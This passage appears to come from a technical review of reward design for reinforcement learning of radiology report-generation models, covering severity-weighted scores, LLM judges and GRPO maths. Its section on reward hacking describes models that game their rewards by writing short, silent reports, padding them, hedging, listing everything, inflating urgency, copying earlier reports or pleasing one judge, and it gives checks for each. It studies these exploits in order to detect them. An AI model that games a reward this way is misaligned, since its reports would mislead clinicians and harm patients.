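The −0.5 comes from the fourth step, with A = 1. On average, reporting the finding earns p − 0.5(1 − p) and leaving it out earns 1 − p. Reporting is better when

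1.5p − 0.5 > 1 − p, or p > 0.6.

For 100 patients who each have a 30% probability of a tension pneumothorax, a model that reported all of them would earn 30 − 35 = −5 points. A model that reported none would earn 70 points but miss 30 tension pneumothoraxes. The illustrative weights in the previous section, which made a miss 20 times as bad as a false report, put the threshold for reporting at about 5%.

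For a finding of any weight w above 0, the same steps give

p > (1 + 2w)/(2 + 3w).

This threshold rises with severity, which is the wrong direction. It is even higher if the X-ray also shows a moderate effusion that the model is sure to report correctly:

| Uncertain finding | Threshold if nothing else is abnormal | Threshold alongside a moderate effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent (w = 1) | 60% | 67% |
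| Actionable (w = 0.5) | 57% | 67% |
| Not actionable (w = 0.25) | 55% | 60% |

The cause is the division by W. Missing the only finding on an X-ray lowers the score from 1 to 0, whether the finding is a tension pneumothorax or an extra rib. Inventing the same finding on an X-ray with nothing to report lowers the score from 1 to −w/(1 + w), which is a bigger drop for an urgent finding. In these cases, a higher weight therefore increases only the penalty for a false alarm.

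Dropping the division would help, but not enough. CRIMSON's weighted error count adds the same weight, w, whether a finding is missed or invented, so w cancels out and the threshold for reporting any finding is a 50% probability. Severity weights like these rank findings by importance, but a score needs separate weights for missing and inventing each finding to determine whether an uncertain one belongs in the report.

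A test that ranks drafts of the same X-ray can't reveal this problem, because it checks only which draft scores higher, while the reporting threshold depends on how much higher. Suppose a developer multiplied the score by 20 whenever the reference contained an urgent finding. The drafts of any one X-ray would stay in the same order, so the test result wouldn't change, but the reporting threshold for a lone urgent finding would fall from 60% to 1.5/21.5, or about 7%.

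The calculation applies to training that maximises the average score. The usual form of GRPO also divides by the spread of scores within each group of drafts, which removes most of the information about how much better one draft is than another. If the drafts for an image differ only in whether they mention the finding, every mention gets the same push up or down regardless of the weights, so multiplying by 20 would have no effect and the threshold becomes 50%.

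### Risk levels in CREST and RadMatch

Guan and colleagues turned their low, medium and high risk ratings into a score called CREST (Clinical Risk-weighted Error Score for Text-generation). They used it to compare three VLMs, DeepSeek VL2, CXR-LLaVA and CheXagent, on 685 expert-annotated MIMIC-CXR cases. CREST assigns risk by the type of error, whereas CRIMSON assigns it by the finding in a particular patient. Physicians can agree on ratings by type more easily in advance, and developers can use the results to choose which kind of mistake to work on first. But a missed tension pneumothorax and a missed rib variant are the same type of error, so they would carry the same risk unless something else in the score separated them.

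Corbière and colleagues' RadMatch (2026) also grades individual findings, on four levels adapted from the American College of Radiology's guidance on urgent results. Unlike CRIMSON, it includes normal statements, so it can penalise the omitted "no pulmonary embolism" described earlier. It also differs from CRIMSON by grading a mismatch according to the more serious of the two statements. If the reference has moderate pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) and the draft has "no oedema", the error counts as urgent even though "no oedema" would be routine by itself.

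RadMatch tracks radiologists' error counts better than CRIMSON does. On ReXVal, its τ was 0.79, against 0.65 for CRIMSON with the same language model. For significant errors in body CT reports, τ was 0.45 for RadMatch, 0.35 for CRIMSON and 0.40 between radiologists. Because radiologists' grades are noisy, RadMatch's higher τ doesn't prove that it judges errors better than they do.

Corbière and colleagues got most of the gain from a single prompt. When they asked the same judge how many significant errors a report contained, it did about as well as with the longer procedure (0.81 on ReXVal and 0.42 on CT). The longer procedure has the advantage of producing a record that a person can check. Three radiologists checked that record for 60 studies and confirmed 98.5% of the matches between findings, but they agreed less with the severity ratings. They downgraded 25 of the 100 errors that RadMatch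 had called significant and upgraded only 10 others.

### Judges that punish harmless differences

Like RadMatch, LLM judges commonly rate too many errors as significant. *ReEvalMed* tests for this directly with a benchmark that pairs MIMIC-CXR reports with rewritten versions. In half of the pairs, the rewrite changes something that matters, such as the size of a mass from 3 cm to 8 cm. In the other half, the change is harmless, such as "severe cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) becoming "moderate-to-severe", or a breathing tube's distance from the point where the windpipe divides changing from 1 cm to 0.9 cm.

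Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, tested eight language models and 11 existing scores on 400 such pairs. The first two columns below give some of their results. The third is a calculation for a more realistic mix of 1,000 drafts, where 100 contain a harmful difference and 900 contain only harmless ones.

| Judge or score | Harmful changes flagged | Harmless changes tolerated | Share of flags that are correct, if 10% of drafts are harmful |
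|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 39% |
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 16% |
| Hulu-Med-32B, a medical model | 100% | 23.0% | 13% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% | 9% |
| BLEU | 19.0% | 19.0% | 3% |

Hulu-Med looks perfect in the first column because it flags nearly everything. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, five out of six penalties would go to drafts with no important errors, so a model in training would mostly learn to copy the reference's wording. The real figures may be a little better, because Lu and colleagues apparently also mark a judge wrong on a harmless pair if it lists no differences.

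BLEU did worse than guessing. Changing "3 cm" to "8 cm" alters one word, while a harmless rewording can alter most of a sentence, so BLEU tends to score the dangerous report higher. Treating a high BLEU score as the warning sign would classify about 81% of both groups correctly.

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues tried splitting the task, so that the judge first listed the differences and then graded each one separately. This raised GPT-5.1's tolerance of harmless changes from 42.5% to 69.5% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 84% to 51%. A prompt that works for one judge may not work for another, or for the next version of the same judge.

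Training helped more consistently. Lu and colleagues had Claude write 4,000 pairs of reports, half with harmful changes and half with harmless ones, and trained the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma on them. The share of harmful changes it flagged rose from 49% to 75.5%, and the share of harmless ones it tolerated rose from 9% to 80%, about level with CRIMSON. A clinician who checked 400 of the training pairs accepted 93%. However, Claude had first analyzed the benchmark's test cases to identify what each type of error looks like. Lu and colleagues told it not to reuse them, but the training pairs may still resemble the test more closely than ordinary reports would.

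### When the judge moves to new reports

CRIMSON's lead over GREEN disappeared when other researchers tested both. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of expert judgements. In the first, from *RadEval* (Xu and Zhang, 2025), experts labelled more than 450 clinically significant errors in chest X-ray reports. The second, RaTE-Eval, covers nine types of scan and 22 body parts, and its experts gave each report an overall score from 0 to 5.

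Bologna and colleagues also tried a simpler score of their own, VERT. Its prompt asks the judge to list errors as GREEN does and then to give the report an overall mark directly, without a formula. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the values of Kendall's τ were:

| Score | RadEval (experts counted errors) | RaTE-Eval (experts gave an overall score) |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GREEN's error count | 0.56 | 0.20 |
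| CRIMSON | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| VERT | 0.37 | 0.45 |

CRIMSON also scored below GREEN on both datasets with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its rules are specific to chest X-rays, which could explain the result on RaTE-Eval but not on RadEval. None of these judges was GPT-5.2, which CRIMSON's designers used, and CRIMSON's long instructions may suit some models better than others. Developers who want to use CRIMSON with a different judge should validate it again first.

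Of the four scores, the error count agreed best with experts on one dataset and worst on the other. Counting errors and judging overall quality are different tasks, and no single score matched experts well on both. Neither task measures how much harm a report would do, so even a high correlation on these datasets would not be enough to meet the previous section's requirements for a reward.

Giving the judge more time to reason did not reliably help. On RaTE-Eval, Claude Opus's τ with the GREEN prompt was 0.45 at the lowest reasoning setting and 0.20 at the highest, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose slightly, from 0.35 to 0.37. Newer models also brought little improvement in Corbière and colleagues' tests. Seven of the eight judges they tried, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had a τ between 0.40 and 0.48 for significant errors in CT reports, and the best open models did about as well as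 the proprietary ones. The radiologists' disagreement about which errors are significant probably limits all of the judges.

Bologna and colleagues also compared the judges' error lists with the experts', one error type at a time, and added known errors to reports to test whether the judges found them. The judges tended to miscount the findings a report had missed, even when their overall scores followed the experts' reasonably well. A developer can test for this before training by deleting one finding at a time from good reports, starting with the most dangerous, and checking that the score falls each time.

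## Training on the score: accuracy, fluency and reward hacking

A score that ranks finished reports sensibly can still be a poor training reward, because training changes the reports to raise their scores. In one experiment, a reward based on matching clinical terms cut a model's reports to less than half their length and made them less accurate. Severity weights can also fail to work as intended. In the published reward that uses them most directly, they don't affect how sure a model should be before it reports a pneumothorax.

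### From scores to word probabilities

GRPO, the training method outlined in the first section, strengthens the reports that score above their group's average. If the rewards are r₁, r₂ and so on, report i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / SD(r),

where SD is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Take the X-ray from the previous section with a tension pneumothorax and a moderate effusion, and suppose that four drafts receive their CRIMSON scores as rewards. The mean is 0.50 and the SD is 0.37:

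| Draft | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both findings | 1.00 | +0.50 | +1.34 |
| Pneumothorax only | 0.67 | +0.17 | +0.45 |
| Effusion only | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| "Normal chest X-ray" | 0 | −0.50 | −1.34 |

The update then works word by word. For each word, the program divides the new probability by the old one to get a ratio, q. Training maximises

min(q × Aᵢ, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ),

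averaged over the words of each report and then over the group, minus a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. The clip function keeps q within limits. With ε = 0.2, a word in a good report gains nothing more from that step once it has become 20% more likely. Gundersen and colleagues set the upper limit further out than the lower one, which lets unlikely words gain ground faster. That should help when only one draft in eight mentions a mass.

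A report's advantage depends on the other drafts in its group. If the group had consisted of two effusion-only drafts and two normal ones, the effusion-only drafts would have had an advantage of +1, and training would have reinforced a report that misses a tension pneumothorax. Dividing by the SD can also magnify trivial differences. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the last draft an advantage of +1.73, which is higher than the perfect report's advantage in the example above.

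The formula also averages over each report's words, so each word of a bad 100-word report gets a tenth of the correction it would get in an equally bad 10-word report. *CARE-X* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called DAPO, which avoids this by averaging over the words of all reports together.

If all the drafts in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, found such ties in 35.5% of groups. Before reinforcement learning, they had the model write ten reports per image, and then favoured the images on which those reports disagreed. This reduced ties to 16.9%, and training on a fifth of the images matched the accuracy of training on all of them. However, if all ten reports miss the same pneumothorax, they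 don't disagree about it, so the method gives low priority to the model's most consistent mistakes.

### Four rewards for one model

Gundersen and colleagues trained RadVLM, their chest X-ray model, with four different rewards and otherwise identical settings. GLEU is a close relative of the word-overlap score BLEU. The results on the test reports, all out of 100 except for RadCliQ and length, were:

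| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |

Training on RadGraph F1 improved that score slightly but made every other measure worse. Gundersen and colleagues call this a strong sign of reward hacking. Yet the other three rewards raised RadGraph F1 by more. Part of the reason may be that the reward was a stricter version of the metric than the one in the table.

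That strictness could also explain the short reports. A true sentence such as "mild atelectasis at both bases" may fail to match because the radiologist phrased it differently, while a stock sentence such as "no pneumothorax" often matches. A model that keeps only its safest sentences avoids most mismatches, but it stops reporting disease, as the fall in CheXbert F1 from 49.0 to 34.1 suggests.

RadCliQ was harder to exploit with very short reports because it combines RadGraph F1 with BERTScore and a comparison of CheXbert labels. A very short report may score well on one of these components, but it would score poorly on the others. Still, models trained on the plain word-overlap reward scored nearly as well on the clinical measures as those trained on RadCliQ, and better on GREEN. Gundersen and colleagues warn against reading much into those GREEN scores, citing earlier work in which models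 raised GREEN by writing longer reports. The two rewards with the highest GREEN scores also produced the longest reports. Statements of normal findings alone can raise a report's GREEN score, as in the previous section's example.

The table's CheXbert column pools all findings, so common ones dominate it. When each of the 14 labels counts equally, the gain from training on RadCliQ shrinks from 8.0 points to 2.9. RadVLM scored 33.4 on this equally weighted measure after that training, while two older models that had only supervised training, CheXagent-2 and LLaVA-Rad, scored 38.7 and 39.2. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have helped most with common findings, but a dangerous finding such as a pneumothorax can be rare.

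### Accuracy and resemblance to the reference

Lu, Yuan and colleagues studied the trade-off between accuracy and fluency directly. Their clinical reward was the F1 score on the 14 CheXbert labels, and their fluency reward was BLEU with a weight of 0.25. They compared three schedules on MIMIC-CXR:

| Training | Clinical F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| F1 reward only | 0.514 | 0.046 |
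| F1 and BLEU from the start | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| F1 first, then F1 and BLEU | 0.516 | 0.097 |

They conclude that mixing the two rewards from the start forces the model to sacrifice accuracy for style. Their evidence is a difference of 0.004 to 0.006 in F1, which could easily come from chance variation between training runs. The effect on BLEU is much larger. A second phase doubled BLEU without lowering F1, so developers can apparently get reports that resemble the references without giving up accuracy on the 14 labels.

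BLEU probably doesn't measure fluency, though. It measures how closely the wording follows one radiologist's report, so a readable report in another style scores badly. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reported a BLEU-4 of 0.045 for MedGemma on the same dataset, about the same as the model trained on F1 alone. Yet the radiologists in Seoul usually found MedGemma's language clear. A BLEU-4 of 0.046 may therefore reflect an unfamiliar style, broken English or anything in between. Some real defects are likely after reinforcement learning, since Chen and colleagues ran a program over their model's output to delete repeated sentences and sentences of fewer than three words.

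The small weight on BLEU also doesn't limit its influence when all eight drafts tie on F1. All the spread in rewards then comes from BLEU, and dividing by that spread cancels the weight of 0.25, so training depends entirely on wording. Tied drafts can still differ in accuracy, because CheXbert labels don't record which side a finding is on. If a draft puts a pneumothorax on the wrong side but matches the reference's wording more closely than a correct draft with the same F1, it will get the higher advantage.

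Readability would work better as a minimum standard. A program could reject drafts with repeated or broken sentences and reward the rest only for their content. Readers could then rate clarity separately, as they did in Seoul, to check that the standard is high enough.

The experiment says even less about harm, because F1 treats all 14 labels alike. It does have a built-in reporting threshold. F1 is twice the number of correct findings divided by the number of reported findings plus the number in the reference. Adding a finding with probability p adds 2p to the top on average and 1 to the bottom, which raises the score when

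p > F1 / 2.

At an F1 of 0.52, the model raises its score by reporting any finding with a probability above about 26%. Consistent with this, the share of positive labels it found rose from 39% to 61% after reinforcement learning, and the share of its reported labels that were correct rose from 44% to 49%. The same threshold applies to every finding, though it should be far lower for a tension pneumothorax than for a harmless rib variant.

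Lu, Yuan and colleagues also tried weighting words by importance in GRPO. Their program measures how strongly each word affects CheXbert's labels for the diseases in the reference, and gives influential words a larger share of the advantage. On the full training set, this raised F1 from 0.507 to 0.516. However, the method can't reward one sentence in a report while penalizing another, so it still reinforces a wrong sentence in an otherwise good report.

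### Severity weights that cancel out

Du, Yang and Li (2025), in *RadHiera*, built severity into the reward itself. Their total reward has three parts: a base score for language and clinical content, a severity-weighted score for the impression, and a consistency score that is 1 if every disease in the impression also appears in the findings and 0 otherwise. The severity-weighted part is

r = Σ w × (TP − FN − FP),

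summed over the possible conditions. For each condition, TP is 1 if both impressions mention it, FN is 1 if only the reference does, and FP is 1 if only the model's does. The weight w is larger for critical conditions such as pneumothorax and pulmonary oedema, but Du and colleagues give no numerical values.

Suppose w is 5 for a pneumothorax and 1 for atelectasis. Missing the pneumothorax lowers the reward by 10 points, from +5 to −5, while missing the atelectasis lowers it by 2. If a model has to choose between two drafts that each miss one of these findings, the draft that misses the atelectasis rightly gets the higher reward.

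The weights, however, don't affect whether a model scores better by reporting an uncertain finding. If the finding has weight w and probability p of being present, reporting it scores w × (p − (1 − p)) on average and leaving it out scores −w × p. Reporting is better when 2p − 1 > −p, or p > 1/3. The weight cancels out, as it did in CRIMSON's weighted error count, so the threshold is 33% for every condition. If a correct finding added T points, a missed finding subtracted M and a false finding subtracted F, the threshold would be F/(F + M + T), which a developer could lower for pneumothorax alone.

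Du and colleagues removed the parts of their reward one at a time. F1 here covers the diagnoses in the impression, and consistency is the share of reports in which the findings support the impression:

| Training on MIMIC-CXR | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.332 | 0.747 |
| Base reward | 0.368 | 0.772 |
| Base and consistency | 0.368 | 0.789 |
| Base and severity-weighted impression | 0.359 | 0.821 |
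| All three | 0.394 | 0.851 |

Adding the severity-weighted part to the base reward alone lowered F1 slightly, and only the full combination raised it. Without confidence intervals, it's hard to tell how much of this pattern is real. Du and colleagues also did not train a version with equal weights, so the gain could come from rewarding the impression separately rather than from weighting it by severity. F1 ignores severity, so the table doesn't show whether the model missed fewer pneumothoraxes.

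GRPO's division by the SD, mentioned in the previous section, can undo even well-chosen costs. Suppose 100 X-rays each have a 10% probability of a tension pneumothorax, a miss costs 20 points and a false report costs 1. The threshold is then about 5%, so the model should report all of them. If half the drafts for each image mention the pneumothorax and they differ in nothing else, the push on each mention is:

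| | 10 X-rays with a pneumothorax | 90 X-rays without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean only | +10 each | −0.5 each | +55 |
| Also dividing by the SD | +1 each | −1 each | −80 |

Standard GRPO would teach the model to leave the pneumothorax out. In practice, drafts also differ in other ways, so dividing by each group's standard deviation removes only part of the difference in penalties. A developer could avoid the problem by dividing every group by the same fixed number, or by multiplying the advantages by a severity factor after the division. Either change would make training depend heavily on a few images with dangerous findings, so the developer would probably need to use larger batches and check those images' reference reports carefully.

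Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, weighted rewards by rarity instead of severity, so their model, ARIVE, receives more for findings that seldom occur in the training data. In a test on 142 abnormal X-rays, removing this weighting left pooled F1 unchanged at 0.505 but lowered the average F1 across labels from 0.444 to 0.400. Rarity is easy to count, and weighting by it stops common findings from dominating. But it can't replace a judgement about harm, because some rare findings, such as an extra rib in the neck, are harmless.

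### A dial for precision and recall

Chen and colleagues let the user choose the balance after training. Precision is the share of reported findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference's findings that the model reported. Their clinical reward is

R = λ × precision + (1 − λ) × recall.

For each training example, the program picks λ at random between 0 and 1, uses it in the reward and feeds it to the model. The model learns to write for every setting, so a hospital can later change λ without retraining. In tests at eleven settings, a higher λ consistently gave higher precision and lower recall. F1 peaked at λ = 0.3, where precision was 0.505 and recall 0.656.

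This is a practical way to let each service decide how much different errors matter, which fixed weights can't do. But a single setting shifts all 14 findings together. An emergency department that favours recall to catch more pneumothoraxes will also get more doubtful reports of atelectasis. A separate setting for each level of severity would be closer to what doctors need, and the same training method could probably provide it. Chen and colleagues have not yet run a reader study, so it is unknown whether the extra findings at a low setting would be useful to radiologists.

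Their ablation also supports the concern about GRPO's division. With the clinical reward, adding group-relative training lowered precision from 0.590 to 0.505 and raised recall from 0.330 to 0.656. The training method changed the balance between invented and missed findings at least as much as a developer might hope to through the reward.

### Rewards from an LLM judge

An LLM judge can notice errors that label and word scores overlook, so several teams have used one in training. *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (2026) adds a sentence-by-sentence comparison by GPT-3.5 to an F1 score on disease labels. The most thoroughly tested example is UniRG-CXR, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*. Its judge, CheXprompt, uses GPT-4 to count the clinical errors in a draft, and the reward is

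1 / (number of errors + 1).

This reward falls by 0.50 when a report goes from no errors to one, but by only 0.03 when it goes from four errors to five. A trivial error in an otherwise perfect report therefore lowers the reward far more than a missed pneumothorax in a poor one, at least before GRPO rescales the rewards.

Liu and colleagues trained the model in two steps, each a single pass through the data. The first step used the components of RadCliQ as rewards, and the second added the judge's reward. In the second step, a penalty kept the model close to the result of the first to prevent it from over-optimising the judge's score. Without the judge, the error count fluctuated during training and did not steadily improve. Dropping the penalty lowered the final score by 2.4%, and combining all the rewards in a single step without the penalty lowered it by 4.9%.

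A run that used only an LLM judge scored 0.77 on the inverse of RadCliQ, where higher is better, against 1.23 for the full method. Only the full method was trained to improve RadCliQ. The comparison shows that a judge alone doesn't produce RadCliQ-style agreement with the reference, but radiologists would have to read both sets of reports to say which was better.

Ranjit and colleagues were also wary of an LLM judge. They trained CARE-X on BERTScore and RadGraph F1 for 5,000 steps, added GREEN with half the total weight for the next 6,000, and removed it for the last 7,500. They expected the model to exploit correlations between the scores if they used all three from the start. They kept CRIMSON out of training and used it as a check. CARE-X had the highest CRIMSON score on all four test sets. On MIMIC-CXR, it scored 0.236, compared with 0.170 for the next best model.

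That is encouraging, but CRIMSON became available too late to score the version from before reinforcement learning, so the lead could come from the data or the model's design. CRIMSON also compares drafts with the same kind of reference report as the training rewards do, so it would not reveal a habit of omitting what radiologists omit. Using it as a held-out metric did show how much the choice of metric matters. On the ReXGradient test set, MedGemma beat CARE-X on GREEN (0.566 to 0.506) but lost on CRIMSON (0.282 to 0.448). GREEN, unlike CRIMSON, gives credit for statements of normal findings, which may explain much of the reversal.

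No published training run appears to have used CRIMSON as the reward. Ranjit and colleagues describe severity-weighted rewards as an open problem.

### What radiologists made of the trained models

Liu and colleagues asked four radiologists, from the United States, Canada and India, to grade reports by UniRG-CXR and three other models. The radiologists saw the current and previous X-rays and counted clinically significant errors:

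| Model | Overall rating (1–5) | Invented or false findings per report | Missed findings per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 0.53 | 1.28 |

UniRG-CXR made the fewest false statements and the fewest omissions. It made 41% fewer false statements than GPT-5 but only 10% fewer omissions, and it still missed three findings for every one it got wrong. For a patient with suspected aspiration (inhaled food or fluid), it wrote only "Small right pleural effusion" and "Right lung opacity". A radiologist marked six clinically significant omissions, including an enlarged heart and an effusion on the left side. If an omission usually does more harm than a false statement, omissions account for most of the remaining harm.

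ARIVE was trained with rewards for disease labels, clinical terms and the location of findings. It beat six other models on all seven automatic clinical scores, but it did not keep that lead when one radiologist graded 100 cases without knowing who or what had written each report. ARIVE's reports needed at most minor edits in 50% of cases, compared with 56% for Qwen3.5, a general-purpose model, and 81% for the original radiologists' reports. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

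Huang, Lin and colleagues used a language model to compare the two models' reports with the references. ARIVE and Qwen3.5 covered similar shares of the reference findings (71% and 73%), but Qwen3.5 added 216 findings that weren't in the references, while ARIVE added 66. Perhaps many of the extra findings were real, or perhaps the radiologist didn't mark down additions heavily. Either way, a reward based on the references would treat all 216 as errors.

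Neither study had radiologists grade the same model before and after reinforcement learning, the comparison needed to show the reward's effect. By the formula in the section on grading model reports, detecting a fall in serious errors from 10% to 5% would take about 430 reports from each version. That is far fewer reports than a program grades during training.

### Exploits and how to check for them

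Severity weights raise the stakes of reward hacking. These are the exploits that developers should expect:

| Exploit | Evidence so far | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Silence: leaving out whatever is uncertain | Observed in RadVLM when trained on RadGraph F1 | Score a fixed normal report on the same X-rays and track misses of dangerous findings |
| Padding with normal statements | Reported for GREEN | Add ten true normal statements and see whether the score rises |
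| Listing everything | Observed in text-only diagnosis | Score each draft against other patients' references |
| Vagueness | Observed in text-only diagnosis | See whether the statement also fits similar but wrong diagnoses |
| Hedging | Predicted | Count how often each hedged phrase turns out to be right |
| Inflating urgency | Predicted | Compare the share of drafts that raise an alarm with the radiologists' share |
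| Copying the previous report | Observed, though not as a result of a reward | Score patients whose condition has changed separately |
| Pleasing one particular judge | Suspected in medical question answering | Score the drafts with a second judge |

A model that always writes "normal" can score well without detecting any abnormalities. Under the CRIMSON formula of Baharoon and colleagues, it would average 0.60 on a test set where 60% of the X-rays have nothing to report, since it would score 1 on those and 0 on the rest. CARE-X's score of 0.666 on one test set, IU-Xray, is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a fixed normal report on the same images.

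It is also hard to train a model to report a finding it usually omits. If a model mentions a pneumothorax in only 1% of its drafts, the probability that at least one draft in a group of eight mentions it is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. In the other 92% of groups, every draft misses it, so a penalty for the miss has no effect, however large. A developer can get around this with supervised training on such cases before reinforcement learning, or by adding a corrected report to the group.

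The clearest evidence of over-reporting comes from a related task, where language models diagnose patients from written case histories. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that added rare diseases to every case because one of them was occasionally right. Other models gave diagnoses so broad that the judge accepted them for many different diseases. The remedy was a penalty for answers that contradicted the known answer or basic medical facts, such as a diagnosis that is impossible for the patient's sex. The penalty also applied to answers that also matched most of the diagnoses the patient's doctors had considered and rejected, because such answers are too vague to be useful.

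Both triggers could work for radiology. "Abnormality at the left lung base" fits pneumonia, atelectasis and an effusion equally well, so it should get little credit for any of them. Scoring a draft against other patients' references is an easy test for listing. If a model's drafts average 0.50 against their own patients' references and 0.45 against random ones, they contain very little about the individual patient.

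A score that ignores hedging can encourage it. Chen and colleagues' reward counts an uncertain finding as positive, so "possible pneumonia" gets the same reward as "pneumonia" when the reference mentions it and the same penalty when it doesn't. That penalty discourages indiscriminate hedging. Excessive hedging is a greater danger with a judge that rewards correct hedged findings but doesn't penalize wrong ones. Radiologists need to express doubt, so a developer shouldn't ban such phrases. If 2% of all scans show a mass, and so do 2% of those whose reports say a mass "cannot be excluded", the phrase carries no information, but it would be useful if the second figure were 20%.

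A model would score higher by inflating urgency if the reward penalized a missed emergency far more than a false alarm. Some of this is intended, since a model ought to mention a tension pneumothorax even when it is probably not there. It becomes an exploit when the penalty for a false alarm stays fixed while doctors grow tired of alarms. False alarms on just 1% of ordinary X-rays would outnumber urgent pneumothoraxes by about 30 to 1. The reward should also take a finding's severity from the reference and the patient's circumstances, never from the draft's wording. Otherwise, the model could score higher by calling a moderate effusion massive.

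Models that receive the patient's previous report can copy it. Liu and colleagues scored the old report, unchanged, as a baseline, and MedGemma and GPT-5 did barely better. Copying works best when the patient's condition hasn't changed, but a model that copies will report a growing tumour as stable. UniRG-CXR scored well above the baseline even for patients whose disease had progressed.

A second judge helps reveal whether a model has learned the quirks of the first. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), GPT-4o and MedGemma both rated a language model's answers to medical questions for accuracy. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 when the model had only supervised training and at 0.31 once a reward model was added. A drop in agreement is a signal for a developer to stop the run and have a radiologist read some of the reports, because the drop doesn't show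 which judge is wrong. The two judges may also miss the same errors.

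## Building reader disagreement into the reward

Radiologists who review the same draft can disagree about what the image shows and about how much a mistake matters. Developers often settle such disputes by majority vote, as *Med-RewardBench* (2025) did for uncertain cases in its benchmark of medical judges. Majority vote discards the disagreement, which a reward could use. If readers differ over a finding, the model can earn reward for stating an accurate probability. If they differ over severity, the penalty can depend on all their grades. Researchers have tested parts of the first idea on report-writing models, but apparently not the second.

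### Stating a probability when readers differ about the image

Suppose six radiologists look at an X-ray and four see a small pleural effusion. If the reward is for matching the majority, the model does best by reporting the effusion as a fact. A developer could instead ask the model for a probability and score it with a proper scoring rule. The model then gets the best average score by stating the true probability, so it gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

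The Brier score is one such rule. Its penalty is (q − y)², where y is 1 for a reader who sees the effusion and 0 for one who doesn't. The average over the six readers is

(4/6)(1 − q)² + (2/6)q² = 2/9 + (q − 2/3)².

This is lowest at q = 2/3, the share of readers who saw the effusion. The 2/9 comes from the readers' disagreement, and no answer can remove it. Not every reasonable-looking formula is proper. If the penalty were simply the distance between q and y, claiming certainty would score best:

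| Stated probability | Average Brier penalty | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 67% | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Radiologists usually express doubt in words, and the same rule can score those words if each phrase has an agreed probability. If "probable" means 70% and "possible" means 30%, "probable effusion" gets an average penalty of 0.22 and "possible effusion" gets 0.36. Leaving out the effusion counts as 0% and gets an average penalty of 0.67.

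The reporting threshold can then account for severity separately. In the earlier example, a 10% probability is enough to report a tension pneumothorax (threshold 5%) but not a rib variant (threshold 80%). A developer can also multiply the Brier penalty by a finding's severity without changing the best q, as long as the multiplier applies whether or not the finding is present. If it applies only when the finding is present, the best q becomes wp/(wp + 1 − p), where w is the multiplier and p the true probability. With w = 20, a model would state 51% for a pneumothorax with a 5% probability.

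The share of readers who see a finding may differ from the probability that it is there. Readers may all overlook the same finding, or they may mean different things by a word such as "opacity". In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025), GRPO raised a chest X-ray model's score for lung opacity from 0.161 to 0.743 on one dataset, but results on two others were mixed. The paper concludes that the model had learned the first dataset's labelling convention. If readers disagree because a label is vague, the developer should define the label better before training a model to predict their disagreement.

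### Experiments with stated confidence

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, trained MedGemma to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, either once for the whole report or after every sentence. Their reward was the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, and they used GREEN to measure correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and measured correctness:

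| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, whole report | 0.642 | 0.106 |
| Calibration error, single sentences | 0.438 | 0.239 |
| Correlation with three raters' scores on 50 reports | 0.069 | 0.268 |

Good calibration alone doesn't help find bad reports, because a model could achieve it by giving every report the same average confidence. This model's scores were somewhat more useful, since the reference supported 56% of sentences with a confidence of 8 or more, compared with 42% of all sentences. But only a third of the sentences reached 8, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend flagging doubtful sentences for review instead of deleting them.

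The experiment used one reference report per patient, so the model's confidence estimates how likely one radiologist is to agree. It also covers only what the model wrote, so a pneumothorax left out of the report gets no probability. A developer could fix this by also asking the model for probabilities on a set list of dangerous findings. No published experiment appears to have trained a report-writing model this way, using the share of several radiologists who saw each finding as the target.

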